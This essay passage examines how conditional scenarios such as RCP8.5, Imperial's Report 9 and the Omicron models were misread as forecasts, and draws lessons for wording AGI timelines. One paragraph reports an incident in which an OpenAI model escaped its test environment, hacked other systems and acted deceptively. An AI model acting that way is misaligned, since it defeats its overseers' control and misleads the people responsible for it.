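Ten years before RCP8.5 existed, climate researchers had argued about whether to prevent this mistake by giving probabilities for scenarios. In 2000 a team working for the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them were. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected the following May in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001). He argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it, and warned that if the experts gave no probabilities, the people using the scenarios would supply their own.

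Two months later, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. There is good reason to hesitate over such guesses, since emissions in 2100 depend on choices people have yet to make, and an official body's estimate may influence those choices. The estimate may also look far more solid than the guesswork behind it.

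The misreading of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's view. Its designers gave it no probability, and many users assumed one anyway by treating it as the most likely future. A number might not have prevented the mistake, since someone who overlooks "90th percentile" can also overlook "10%".

The designers of the newest scenarios still side with Grübler and Nakicenovic. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios to replace the old ones and judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor to be "implausible". They declined to give probabilities because calculating them requires subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they said their High scenario was meant to be "as high as plausible", and they expected people to consider it less likely than the scenarios in the middle.

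Kopp's *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) cites projections that give only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, with a median of 5.1. Under the rule used earlier for planning dates, a 0.5% chance justifies a precaution only if the harm it would prevent is more than 200 times its cost. A sea wall around a nuclear power station might pass that test, but many projects that sound cheaper would fail it. Someone who believed RCP8.5 was the most likely future would approve nearly all of them.

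### What the label cost

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) listed RCP8.5 among its examples of misleading science in government. The order correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters were among those scientists.

The order also required federal employees to be open about how likely their scenarios were, which is close to what Schneider had wanted. But under the next sentence, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law required it or where the scenarios were otherwise pertinent. That exception is broad, but a complaint about presenting an unlikely future as likely had still become a reason to be wary of planning for unlikely futures at all.

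After the new scenarios came out, Trump wrote on 16 May 2026 that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that RCP8.5 was "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had not designed RCP8.5 and had made no such admission. Several newspapers repeated parts of the claim, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". Yandell (2026) explained in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was regularly scheduled and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels. Trump presented an update as an admission of error, as newspapers did when they reported a "delay" to *AI 2027*.

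He also mentioned only the welcome part of the revision, the removal of the highest pathways. The new set drops the lowest ones too, because the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to climate policy. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had been a plausible future in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues agree that progress has been real, but they warn against measuring it from RCP8.5. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. The average of the no-policy scenarios was about 3.5°C, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is 0.7°C. Someone who mistakes the worst case for a forecast will exaggerate the danger at first, and later how much of it the warning averted. AI risk advocates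 could overstate their success in this way in 2028 if they credit themselves with preventing everything in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*.

By then, American scientists had changed their labels for emissions pathways. The Fifth National Climate Assessment, a federal report from 2023, called RCP8.5 "very high" and RCP4.5 "intermediate". The National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) praised these terms for better reflecting how likely each pathway was. The Trump administration still proposed to amend the report in August 2026, saying that its high-emission scenarios were not "plausible policy-relevant baseline futures", as quoted in SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*.

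Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agreed that RCP8.5 was not a central scenario and replied that the report had never said it was. He objected to the word "policy-relevant". Engineers design defences for floods they don't expect, and regulators test banks against crashes they don't expect. High-emission runs are also useful to science because more models reach 4°C of warming, which lets researchers study the effects. The world could still get that hot on lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate. The chance is about 2% under the new medium scenario.

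The administration was hostile to climate policy anyway, so RCP8.5 can't explain the whole attack. But the old label allowed the president to use climate scientists' own words against climate science in his order. Accurate labels were adopted twelve years after the pathway was published, too late to prevent that.

### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

The "reasonable worst case" in Britain's risk register is bad enough to test a plan properly, but it excludes scenarios so improbable that preparing for them would waste money. Britain's best-known number from the Covid-19 pandemic came instead from a calculation of what would happen if nobody responded to the virus.

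On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020), led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published its ninth report. *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a summary by researchers at Oxford's CEBM, gives the report's main assumptions and results. If each infected person at first infected 2.4 others and nobody took precautions, the virus would infect 81% of the population. Daily deaths would peak after about three months, and total deaths would reach roughly 510,000 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

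Ferguson's team did not expect half a million deaths. Report 9 says it is "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour substantially even if the government ordered nothing. Like RCP8.5, the half-million figure described a world without a policy to show what one might prevent.

Some reporters made clear that the highest death tolls assumed no action. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) said that the outbreak "could" kill more than half a million people in Britain "with no mitigating measures at all". It also reported that 250,000 people could die under the plan ministers had been following until then, a figure that mattered more to them. CleanTechnica's *Imperial College Epidemiologists Report Forecasts Up To 2.2 Million COVID-19 Deaths* presented the no-action case as a forecast in its headline but stated that assumption in the article.

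Boris Johnson's government tightened its advice the same day and imposed a lockdown a week later, so the condition no longer held. On 25 March Ferguson told MPs that, with restrictions in place and more hospital capacity, British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. This was 96% below the figure from nine days earlier, but the two figures assumed different policies, so the second was not a revision of the first. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, found that one widely shared account of his evidence to MPs had wrongly attributed claims to a news report.

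Ferguson's lower number, 20,000 deaths, was a forecast for the policy Britain had actually adopted, and it proved too low before the end of April. Nobody can check the half million, because the scenario it assumed never happened. The more reassuring forecast is therefore the better evidence for a critic who wants to show that Ferguson was wrong.

### Why the modellers left out good news

In December 2021 a new COVID-19 variant, Omicron, was spreading through England, and nobody yet knew how severe it would be. Barnard and Davies (2021), at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, modelled what it might do by the following April under different assumptions about how well it escaped people's immunity and how well booster vaccines worked. In mid-December, government advisers said that without further restrictions, modelling pointed to a peak of at least 3,000 hospital admissions a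 day in England.

Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, which opposed another lockdown, asked on Twitter why the modellers had not included a scenario in which Omicron was mild. Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling committee, replied publicly and, according to the magazine, seemed to wonder what the point of such a scenario would be. "We generally model what we are asked to model," he wrote, and explained that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that called for a decision.

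His answer spread quickly. City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant* reported it as a revelation. In *Mr Javid's arguments for greater lockdown* (2021), the Conservative MP John Redwood wrote that modellers "have not been modelling better outcomes" and that many people were tired of "alarmist scientific forecasts".

Redwood's charge was too broad, and Medley had described his committee's work less favourably than it deserved. The committee's statement of 19 December, SPI-M-O (2021), included University of Warwick modelling in which Omicron was 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as severe as Delta, the previous variant. A government article, *It's not true Covid-19 modellers look only at worst outcomes*, made the same point about the modelling in general. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling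 misunderstanding* called the row an unfortunate misunderstanding, "deliberate or not", but said Medley's tweets had created plenty of room for it.

Nelson still had a good question, because Medley's reasoning works only for preparations whose downsides are small compared with the harm they prevent. Suppose a severe wave would do 10 units of harm. If extra hospital staff would prevent that harm at an expense equivalent to half a unit, hiring them makes sense whenever the chance of a severe wave is above 5%, which is clear without modelling the mild case. But if a lockdown would prevent the same harm while doing 6 units of its own, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 60%. A minister deciding on a lockdown therefore needs to know how likely the mild case is.

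The same distinction applies to AGI. A 15% chance of AGI by 2027 may be enough to justify protecting AI models from theft but far too low to justify halting an industry. An advocate who uses the same date to argue for both will need to give the probability when arguing for the halt.

Medley and other modellers replied in The Spectator that the worst case often gets the most attention but is only one of many possible futures. On 22 December, the London School's team had to clear up another confusion in *Omicron scenarios* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021). They explained that by Omicron being as severe as Delta, they meant as severe in someone with no immunity. Since Omicron was mostly infecting people who had some protection, the severity doctors saw would be lower. The team also added scenarios in which the variant was only 70% as severe. A House of Commons committee later called Medley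 to answer questions about modelling.

England imposed no further restrictions, and admissions peaked below 3,000 a day. This time the condition had held, so critics were right that the mid-December statement was too pessimistic. People may have avoided crowds before Christmas without being told to, which would explain some of the gap. But Ferguson's team had warned about this kind of behaviour in 2020, so it should not have surprised the modellers.

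### Deadlines for saving the climate

A climate deadline, much like a planning date, names a year by which people should have acted, and the worst consequences may come decades later. In October 2018 an IPCC report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Since 2030 was 12 years away, campaigners began to say that the world had 12 years left to avoid disaster. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called this deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". Climate damage grows with every fraction of a degree, so nothing in particular happens at the end of 2030, but emissions did need to fall fast.

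In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued that talk of a climate deadline was risky enough that the IPCC should step in. They wanted the panel to take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the deadline's credibility. That is a lot to ask of a misquoted author, but only the IPCC could have corrected the error with much authority.

The blog HotWhopper, which defends climate science, replied that the critics were too timid. Its post *Don't kill climate deadlines* (2019) argued that scientists would do better to be attacked when the world doesn't end than blamed for letting it end. It also pointed out that people work harder towards a near deadline than a distant one. If the world missed the deadline, the post argued, governments would be at fault, not the scientists who had set it. That is correct if everyone understands the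 date as a time to act by, but people who have heard it as the date of the disaster will blame the scientists.

In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in Nature that there were "three years to safeguard our climate". They said the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising after 2020 or even stayed level. When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) used the essay as its example of the problem.

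Six years later, the essay's warning looks roughly right about the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then recovered, and Van Vuuren's team now has no scenario that keeps warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. But nothing visible happened on the day the deadline expired, so the warning looked like a false alarm. Warnings about AGI could look like false alarms for the same reason if the last good chance to prepare comes a year or two before AGI arrives.

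Other warnings that named a date have been wrong. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none of those 48 had come true. Fischbeck noted in a university summary of the study that many were stated with no uncertainty about the date.

If the 48 failed forecasts were independent and each had about a 1.4% chance of coming true, there would be about a 50% chance that all of them would fail. Anyone who had put the chance of each coming true much higher was therefore probably overconfident. But many of the forecasts must have overlapped, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent ones would be. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that we can only observe apocalyptic forecasts failing, because a successful one might leave nobody to count it.

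Their other main finding was that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. This helps explain why the record looks so bad, because the public is more likely to see overconfident forecasts and may judge climate scientists by dates that other people gave. Toner and Krueger made the same complaint about AGI.

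### Did people stop trusting the experts?

These disputes gave opponents something to quote, but showing that they reduced public trust is much harder. Trump stated in his executive order that confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over the previous five years. He gave no figures, and he blamed school closures, retracted papers and diversity policies as well as the RCP8.5 emissions pathway. Even an exact measurement of the fall wouldn't show how much of it was due to RCP8.5 and how much to the pandemic.

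Climate and epidemic modellers' influence on policy is easier to trace, and it did not disappear. Ministers acted on Report 9 within hours and were still commissioning scenarios from modellers 21 months later, though they decided against new restrictions in England. Climate researchers went on to design new pathways for the next IPCC assessment. The clearest loss of influence was in Washington, where the government was already looking for reasons to reject the advice, much as it was when White House advisers dismissed AI risk advocates in August 2025.

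### What AGI forecasters lack

Climate scientists and epidemiologists could correct a misreading through well-known institutions. After Trump's post, the IPCC stated that it does not own or produce the scenarios. Medley's committee published the severity figures that its critics said were missing. AGI forecasters have no such body. The AI Futures Project can correct a newspaper about its own forecast, but it can't speak for Anthropic or for a researcher who never named a year. But a well-known institution is also an easy target, and Trump blamed the IPCC for a pathway that others had designed.

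The older fields also have models that most of their experts accept. To estimate warming under the new medium scenario, researchers ran a climate model 841 times with different assumptions about the climate's sensitivity and the carbon cycle. They found a median of 2.8°C, with 90% of the results between 2.1°C and 3.7°C. Those figures depend on the emissions pathway, which nobody can predict well, but physics constrains the rest. AGI forecasters have to guess at nearly everything, and the AI Futures Project's model had given little warning of what METR reported in November. If an AGI forecaster gives a probability, as Schneider wanted, it is therefore much closer to a personal judgement.

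Finally, in epidemics and climate, people can measure what happened. Hospitals count admissions every day, so it was clear within about a month that the Omicron wave was smaller than modellers had feared. Researchers compare emissions with the old pathways every year, so they could see RCP8.5 becoming less plausible long before 2100. AGI forecasters have partial substitutes, such as METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, which they can use to find out early that their forecasts are wrong. But people define AGI differently, so no comparable measurement can settle whether it has arrived.

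## Ways of speaking that keep the condition visible

AGI forecasters have no official body to correct headlines, so they need wording that still makes sense after someone else shortens it. A speaker can put a probability beside the date, give a range of years, or start with the reason for preparing. She can also state her assumption in the title, say in advance what a year without major AI advances would mean, or ask for a plan that covers both early and late AGI. Each of these makes the message longer or less dramatic, and many writers assume that qualifications bore people.

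### Do qualifications put people off?

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments on whether caveats make researchers seem more cautious and stories less interesting. In the first, 164 people read nine short stories adapted from university press releases. Some stories ended with a sentence calling for more research, some added a specific reason for doubt, and some had no caveat. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, and the other half rated how interesting the story was. Across the first three experiments, caveats made researchers seem more cautious without making the stories less interesting.

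In the fourth experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish. Neither a caveat nor a qualifying word in the headline affected their choices, and students who rejected a release rarely mentioned the caveat.

Records of real news coverage mostly agree. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 428 press releases that made causal claims from correlational research. Only 62 included a caveat, and 63% of those got into the news, compared with 47% of the rest. Among releases that gave advice, which are closer to what our adviser is doing, 48% of those with a caveat got into the news, compared with 56% of those without. Only 29 of the advice releases had a caveat, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

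The same research group then ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). The group received 312 press releases just before publication and suggested changes to some of them. One change matched the wording of the main claims to the evidence, so that claims based on correlational studies used "may" or "might". Another added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices accepted about six in ten of the suggestions. Neither change measurably reduced news coverage.

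It is less clear from the trial whether the cautious wording reached the public. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to improve the wording and in 52% when they hadn't. Many of the untouched releases were already careful, which made any effect hard to see. The gap is much larger, 60% to 32%, when releases are grouped by their final wording, but those groups weren't randomly assigned. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, only 20% of the resulting news stories had one.

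If a caveat is in a separate sentence, a journalist can quote the claim without it. An adviser would therefore do better to write "a 15% chance of AGI by 2027" than to write "AGI by 2027" and explain her doubts in the next paragraph.

Caution may still lose the adviser readers on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues used a language model to score the uncertainty of over two million Twitter posts about scientific findings (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, 2024). People shared the more uncertain posts less often, and an experiment with specially written posts gave the same result. Even if an editor is willing to print her caveat, people online will probably share a rival's confident date more often.

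### A probability beside the date

In January 2026 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, argued in *AI Risk timelines* that advocates should lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the year by which it has a 50% chance. He wrote that the 10% date is the real deadline when the whole world is at stake. He thought the 10% date was 2026, though he conceded in a footnote that other forecasts would make it 2027.

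Colbourn's rule turns a planning date into a statement short enough for a headline, such as "10% chance of AGI this year", so an editor would have to remove the number on purpose. The number also limits how much trust the speaker loses if AGI doesn't arrive that year. On the assumptions used earlier, a listener who heard 10% should lower his trust in the speaker only from 50% to 48%. After ten separate claims like this, each followed by a year without AGI, his trust should fall to 30%.

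A probability is of little use to listeners who don't know what event it refers to. One critic who replied to Colbourn objected to how the event was defined rather than to the number. In one of the forecasts behind Colbourn's figure, an AI counted as "weak AGI" if it could pass a version of the Turing test, solve some language puzzles, do well in a school mathematics exam and finish an old video game. The critic said that a company could train a system for exactly those tasks, and that such a system need not be dangerous. Colbourn answered that one system able to do all four could probably do much else, but later accepted part of the criticism.

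Even careful readers can quote a probability correctly and then attach it to a different event. Wennerberg accurately quoted Shlegeris's 20% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, but then described how he would feel if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of human extinction *next year*. Neither man had said that. Shlegeris's 20% included wars and other collateral damage, and Hubinger's figure covered ten years.

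Numbers seem to be a safer way to express doubt than words. In their review of earlier experiments, Stavrova and colleagues report that expressing uncertainty caused small losses of trust, mostly when speakers used words such as "might" and not when they gave numerical ranges. But a figure such as "15%" can mislead listeners by sounding like a measurement when it is a personal judgement.

### Warnings that sound too calm

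Wennerberg's larger complaint is that careful wording makes advocates hard to believe. He says that he, like most people, would be out of his mind with fear if he thought extinction next year was a serious possibility, so a researcher who discusses it in measured prose strikes him as very peculiar. He contrasts the researchers with the protest group Stop AI, whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and whose sincerity nobody doubts. Their posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which has no condition for readers to miss.

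A reader of Colbourn's post similarly said that he would probably go fairly crazy if he held Colbourn's beliefs. Colbourn replied that few people went mad over the threat of nuclear war. The reply is a good answer to Wennerberg too. Millions of people took the Cold War seriously and still went to work, so staying calm isn't evidence that someone is insincere.

Wennerberg is right, though, that a warning can get lost among its qualifications. Shlegeris put everything he needed into one sentence, which gave a rough probability, a period of a year and the possibility that the reader would be "dead or enslaved". But he surrounded it with too much text. He could have put that sentence first and left the reasoning for people who wanted it, without making his claim stronger.

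### A range of years

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, argues against giving any single year. Ord says that well-informed people disagree too much about AI timelines for anyone to be confident in a narrow estimate, and that most experts are individually very unsure as well. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between three and a hundred years from now.

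Ord thinks that most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He imagines an intelligent policymaker concluding from Kokotajlo's forecast that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come, since it might be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits this undersells the forecast but considers it a much better summary than "four years", the time until Kokotajlo's median date.

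One of Ord's readers asked what to tell friends who don't think in probabilities. He had tried "could well be between 2030 and 2040", which they seemed to find hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This works well because it gives 2030 as a date to plan for and 2040 as a forecast. A reporter who uses only the first half will probably keep the words "can't rule out", but one who uses only the second half may leave readers thinking there is plenty of time.

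Another reader proposed giving three dates, by which the chance of AGI reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. Based on the earlier table of beliefs, our adviser's would be 2028, 2033 and some time after 2045. Together they describe her view far better than any one date, but a headline has room for only one, and the reader with the puzzled friends thought three numbers would confuse those friends even more.

A range in a title has to be very wide to be accurate. Someone suggested online that *AI 2027* could have been called "AI2027-2047", then pointed out that even this would have understated the uncertainty. At one point, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

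A broad forecast can be tested against a narrow one if its author puts probabilities on it. Without them, critics can fairly object that a speaker who allows for anything between three years and a hundred can never be wrong. If someone says only "between 2030 and 2040", nobody can fault her until 2041. But Ord also gives about a 20% chance within five years. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030. Ignoring the difference between the two men's definitions, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Ord by 80 to 50 if 2031 begins without such AI, and Kokotajlo by 50 to 20 if it has arrived.

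### The reason before the date

Stuart Russell prefers to argue for preparation without relying on a near date. He told Obsolete's author that the case "isn't about imminence". In his interview with MIT Technology Review, he asked people to imagine an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. When to start depends on how long the work takes, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control AI that is more capable than we are.

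The asteroid comparison is imperfect because astronomers would know exactly when the asteroid was coming, while AGI forecasters don't know when AGI will arrive. That uncertainty strengthens Russell's argument, because AGI might arrive earlier than expected.

Advocates who don't predict a near date give critics less to check, but critics may still argue about dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made many people take the danger of AI seriously, wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni still criticised him, disputing his surveys of when experts expected such AI. Russell defended Bostrom in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

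Russell's message, "AI danger isn't about imminence", could also easily be shortened to "AI danger not imminent, says leading expert", which a busy minister would take as permission to do nothing. The speaker can avoid this by saying how long the safety work could take instead of giving a date for AGI. "Making AI safe could take decades" gives a reason to start now without predicting a year that could turn out wrong. But it also gives officials no deadline, so a government that accepts the argument may still put the work off until after the next election.

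### Does a nearer date make people act?

Advocates who name a near year often hope to make people feel more urgency. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to replace people in many kinds of job by 2026. Others read the same message with the date changed to 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

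UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the main results. Nearer dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading about any of the three dates did raise concern about unemployment on average, but it didn't change which policies people wanted. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers thought this might be because people found it more believable. (The same article begins by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with that result.)

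This is the most direct evidence on near dates, but it concerns jobs rather than catastrophe, and AI was far less capable in March 2024. Ministers may also respond to a date when voters don't, because they have budgets and parliamentary timetables to plan. Still, the experiment suggests that an advocate who stops naming a near year in public won't lose much urgency.

A real incident may make catastrophic risk far more credible than warnings do. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in July 2026, the messages used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face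 incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that catastrophic risk then stopped seeming like scaremongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds and gives no numbers for the effect, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the story. In the first round, it found that people supported all six policies it described, including safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. An advocate for those policies may therefore not need to convince people about AGI, let alone its date.

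Campaigners had reached a similar view the year before. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suspected that *AI 2027* felt unrealistic to many people because it depends on exponential growth, which almost everyone underestimates.

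Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that worked. Their advice also has a drawback for people whose main worry is AGI, because a voter who is angry about what chatbots do to children may support rules to prevent it but have no opinion on whether AI companies should protect their models from theft.

### An assumption in the title

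In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its second big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and this time put the purpose in the title. The group explained that it was called Plan A because it was "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

Specialist publications mostly got this right. SmarterX's headline, *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, mentions both the plan and the delay. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan was a wish list, not another prediction. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* also explained the difference clearly, although its web address contains the word "forecast".

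These writers were more willing to read the whole document than the newspapers that had reported a "delay" in January, so this isn't a fair test of what the wider press would do. The short form, "AI 2040", leaves out the word "plan". Anyone who remembers "AI 2027" could think the same group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, when 2040 is the date it wants, not the date it expects.

The plan also contains a forecast. If 2030 passes without superintelligence and without any deal between governments, critics can fairly say the starting point was wrong. In November, the authors already seemed to think 2030 was too late.

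The title of the same group's November update could have stated its assumption without getting longer. The update was called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Without a Slowdown, the Intelligence Explosion Will Probably Happen in 2027" has the same number of words and includes both the condition and the doubt that the real title left out. It is a duller title, because it drops "after all", which led readers to expect a reversal.

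A condition can become an excuse if the speaker never says what would meet it. "Without a slowdown" is much more useful if the speaker has also said how long the slowdown would have to be, as Lifland did when he estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay in days.

### Saying beforehand what a quiet year would mean

An advocate can also say in advance how she will react if the year passes without AGI. In November 2026, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and added that he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed AI down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. This implies that he would change his mind only a little if 2027 passed without one, and more if 2028 did too. Greenblatt's test for Anthropic, which has a deadline at the start of July 2027, does the same for someone else's forecast.

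Our adviser could be more exact by publishing both her forecast and the probability at which she thinks preparation is worthwhile. Suppose she holds the beliefs in the table near the beginning, and 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI. If she learns nothing else in that time, she should give AGI about a 15% chance of arriving in 2028. That is still three times her 5% threshold for preparing, so her advice should not change. But her median will move from 2033 to about 2037, only because two of the years in which AGI might have come are over. A newspaper could report this as a four-year delay, and she would be in a much better position if she had published both figures in 2026.

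An advocate should also say what would make her change her advice. At the recent pace of a doubling every four months, the tasks AI can complete would be eight times as long after a year. If their length doesn't double during 2027, the case for early AGI would be seriously weakened. She could promise to lower her estimate of its likelihood if that happens, and name a day in January 2028 when she will publish the result. Fixing the date in advance would keep her from waiting for a month when the data favor her forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo have already shown that grading forecasts in public is practical.

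None of this will get into a headline when she first says it. It is meant for the journalist who rings in January 2028 to ask whether she was wrong, and for colleagues who have to decide whether to go on trusting her. People can hold her to what she said, because it was on record before the event and had numbers in it, though a hostile reader may say that she was preparing her excuses. She also can't explain 2027 in whatever way suits her once it is over.

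### A plan for early and late arrival

Mowshowitz advises making plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. This advice is mainly about planning, but it also changes what an advocate says. An advocate who asks for such a plan is clearly not claiming to know when the events will come.

His test is hard to pass. He writes that he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it's built in 2027. On that view, the only good plan for early arrival is one that gains time, and he thinks companies or governments might still agree to slow down. Less ambitious measures can pass more easily. Protecting AI models from theft, for example, helps whether AGI arrives soon or takes years. Training several hundred government inspectors helps only if it takes years, so a government that wants inspectors also needs a measure it can use next spring.

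Ord reaches a similar conclusion, though his worry is that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on AI transforming the world soon. He still wants governments to do more in case it does. He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. Since he gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time, he reasons that writing the book keeps 80% of its value. One commenter disagreed with the balance, arguing that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early.

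Ord also thinks that people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to make public statements that would discredit them if AGI is slow to come. An advocate who follows this advice gives up some of the persuasive force of naming a single deadline. Planning for both early and late arrival also costs more than planning for one, and a minister may choose only the cheaper half of the plan.

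### "Assume AGI by 2027", cut to ten words

Suppose the adviser speaks to the committee again, and a sub-editor has to sum up her view in a ten-word headline. She could replace "assume AGI by 2027" with any of the three phrasings below. Each comes with two headlines, one by someone who understood her and one by someone in a hurry.

| What the adviser says | Careful headline | Careless headline |
|---|---|---|
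| "There is a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. That is enough to justify having a plan ready, because being caught without one would do so much harm." | AGI has 15% chance of arriving by 2027, expert warns | AGI could arrive by 2027, expert warns in urgent plea |
| "An emergency plan for AGI will take years to write and test. We can't rule out AGI before 2030, so the government should start now." | Start AGI plan now because it takes years, says expert | AGI could arrive before 2030 and ministers have no plan |
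| "The government needs a plan that works whether AGI arrives in 2027 or in 2040." | AGI plan must work for both 2027 and 2040: expert | AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2040, expert tells MPs |

A careful headline keeps the first statement's probability but drops the advice to prepare. Readers of that headline who began with 50% trust in her should still have 46% if 2027 passes without human-level AI. A careless headline drops the number and leaves only "could". If readers take "could" to mean one chance in three, their trust falls to 41%, which is still far above the 9% left by "Human-level AI will arrive by 2027".

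The careful headline drops the date from her second statement, so nobody will be able to say in January 2028 that she was wrong, but nobody will know how soon she wanted the plan either. The careless headline includes a year, but it is 2030, so complaints would start in January 2030 instead of January 2028. It also mentions that there is no plan, which was her main point.

The careless headline for her third statement is the least faithful of the six, because it turns a planning range into a firm prediction, when she gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving after 2040 or not at all. But the mistake would do her little harm in 2028, because the headline is consistent with AGI not arriving in 2027. If AGI does arrive in 2027, she will have told the government to be ready.

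She can improve her chances by writing the headline herself. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, news headlines were more likely to match the evidence when the press releases did. The adviser's trouble began when a press officer wrote "Government must prepare for AGI by 2027, expert warns". If he had used the careful headline from the first row, the journalist on a deadline would have seen a number and not had to guess why an expert had named that year.
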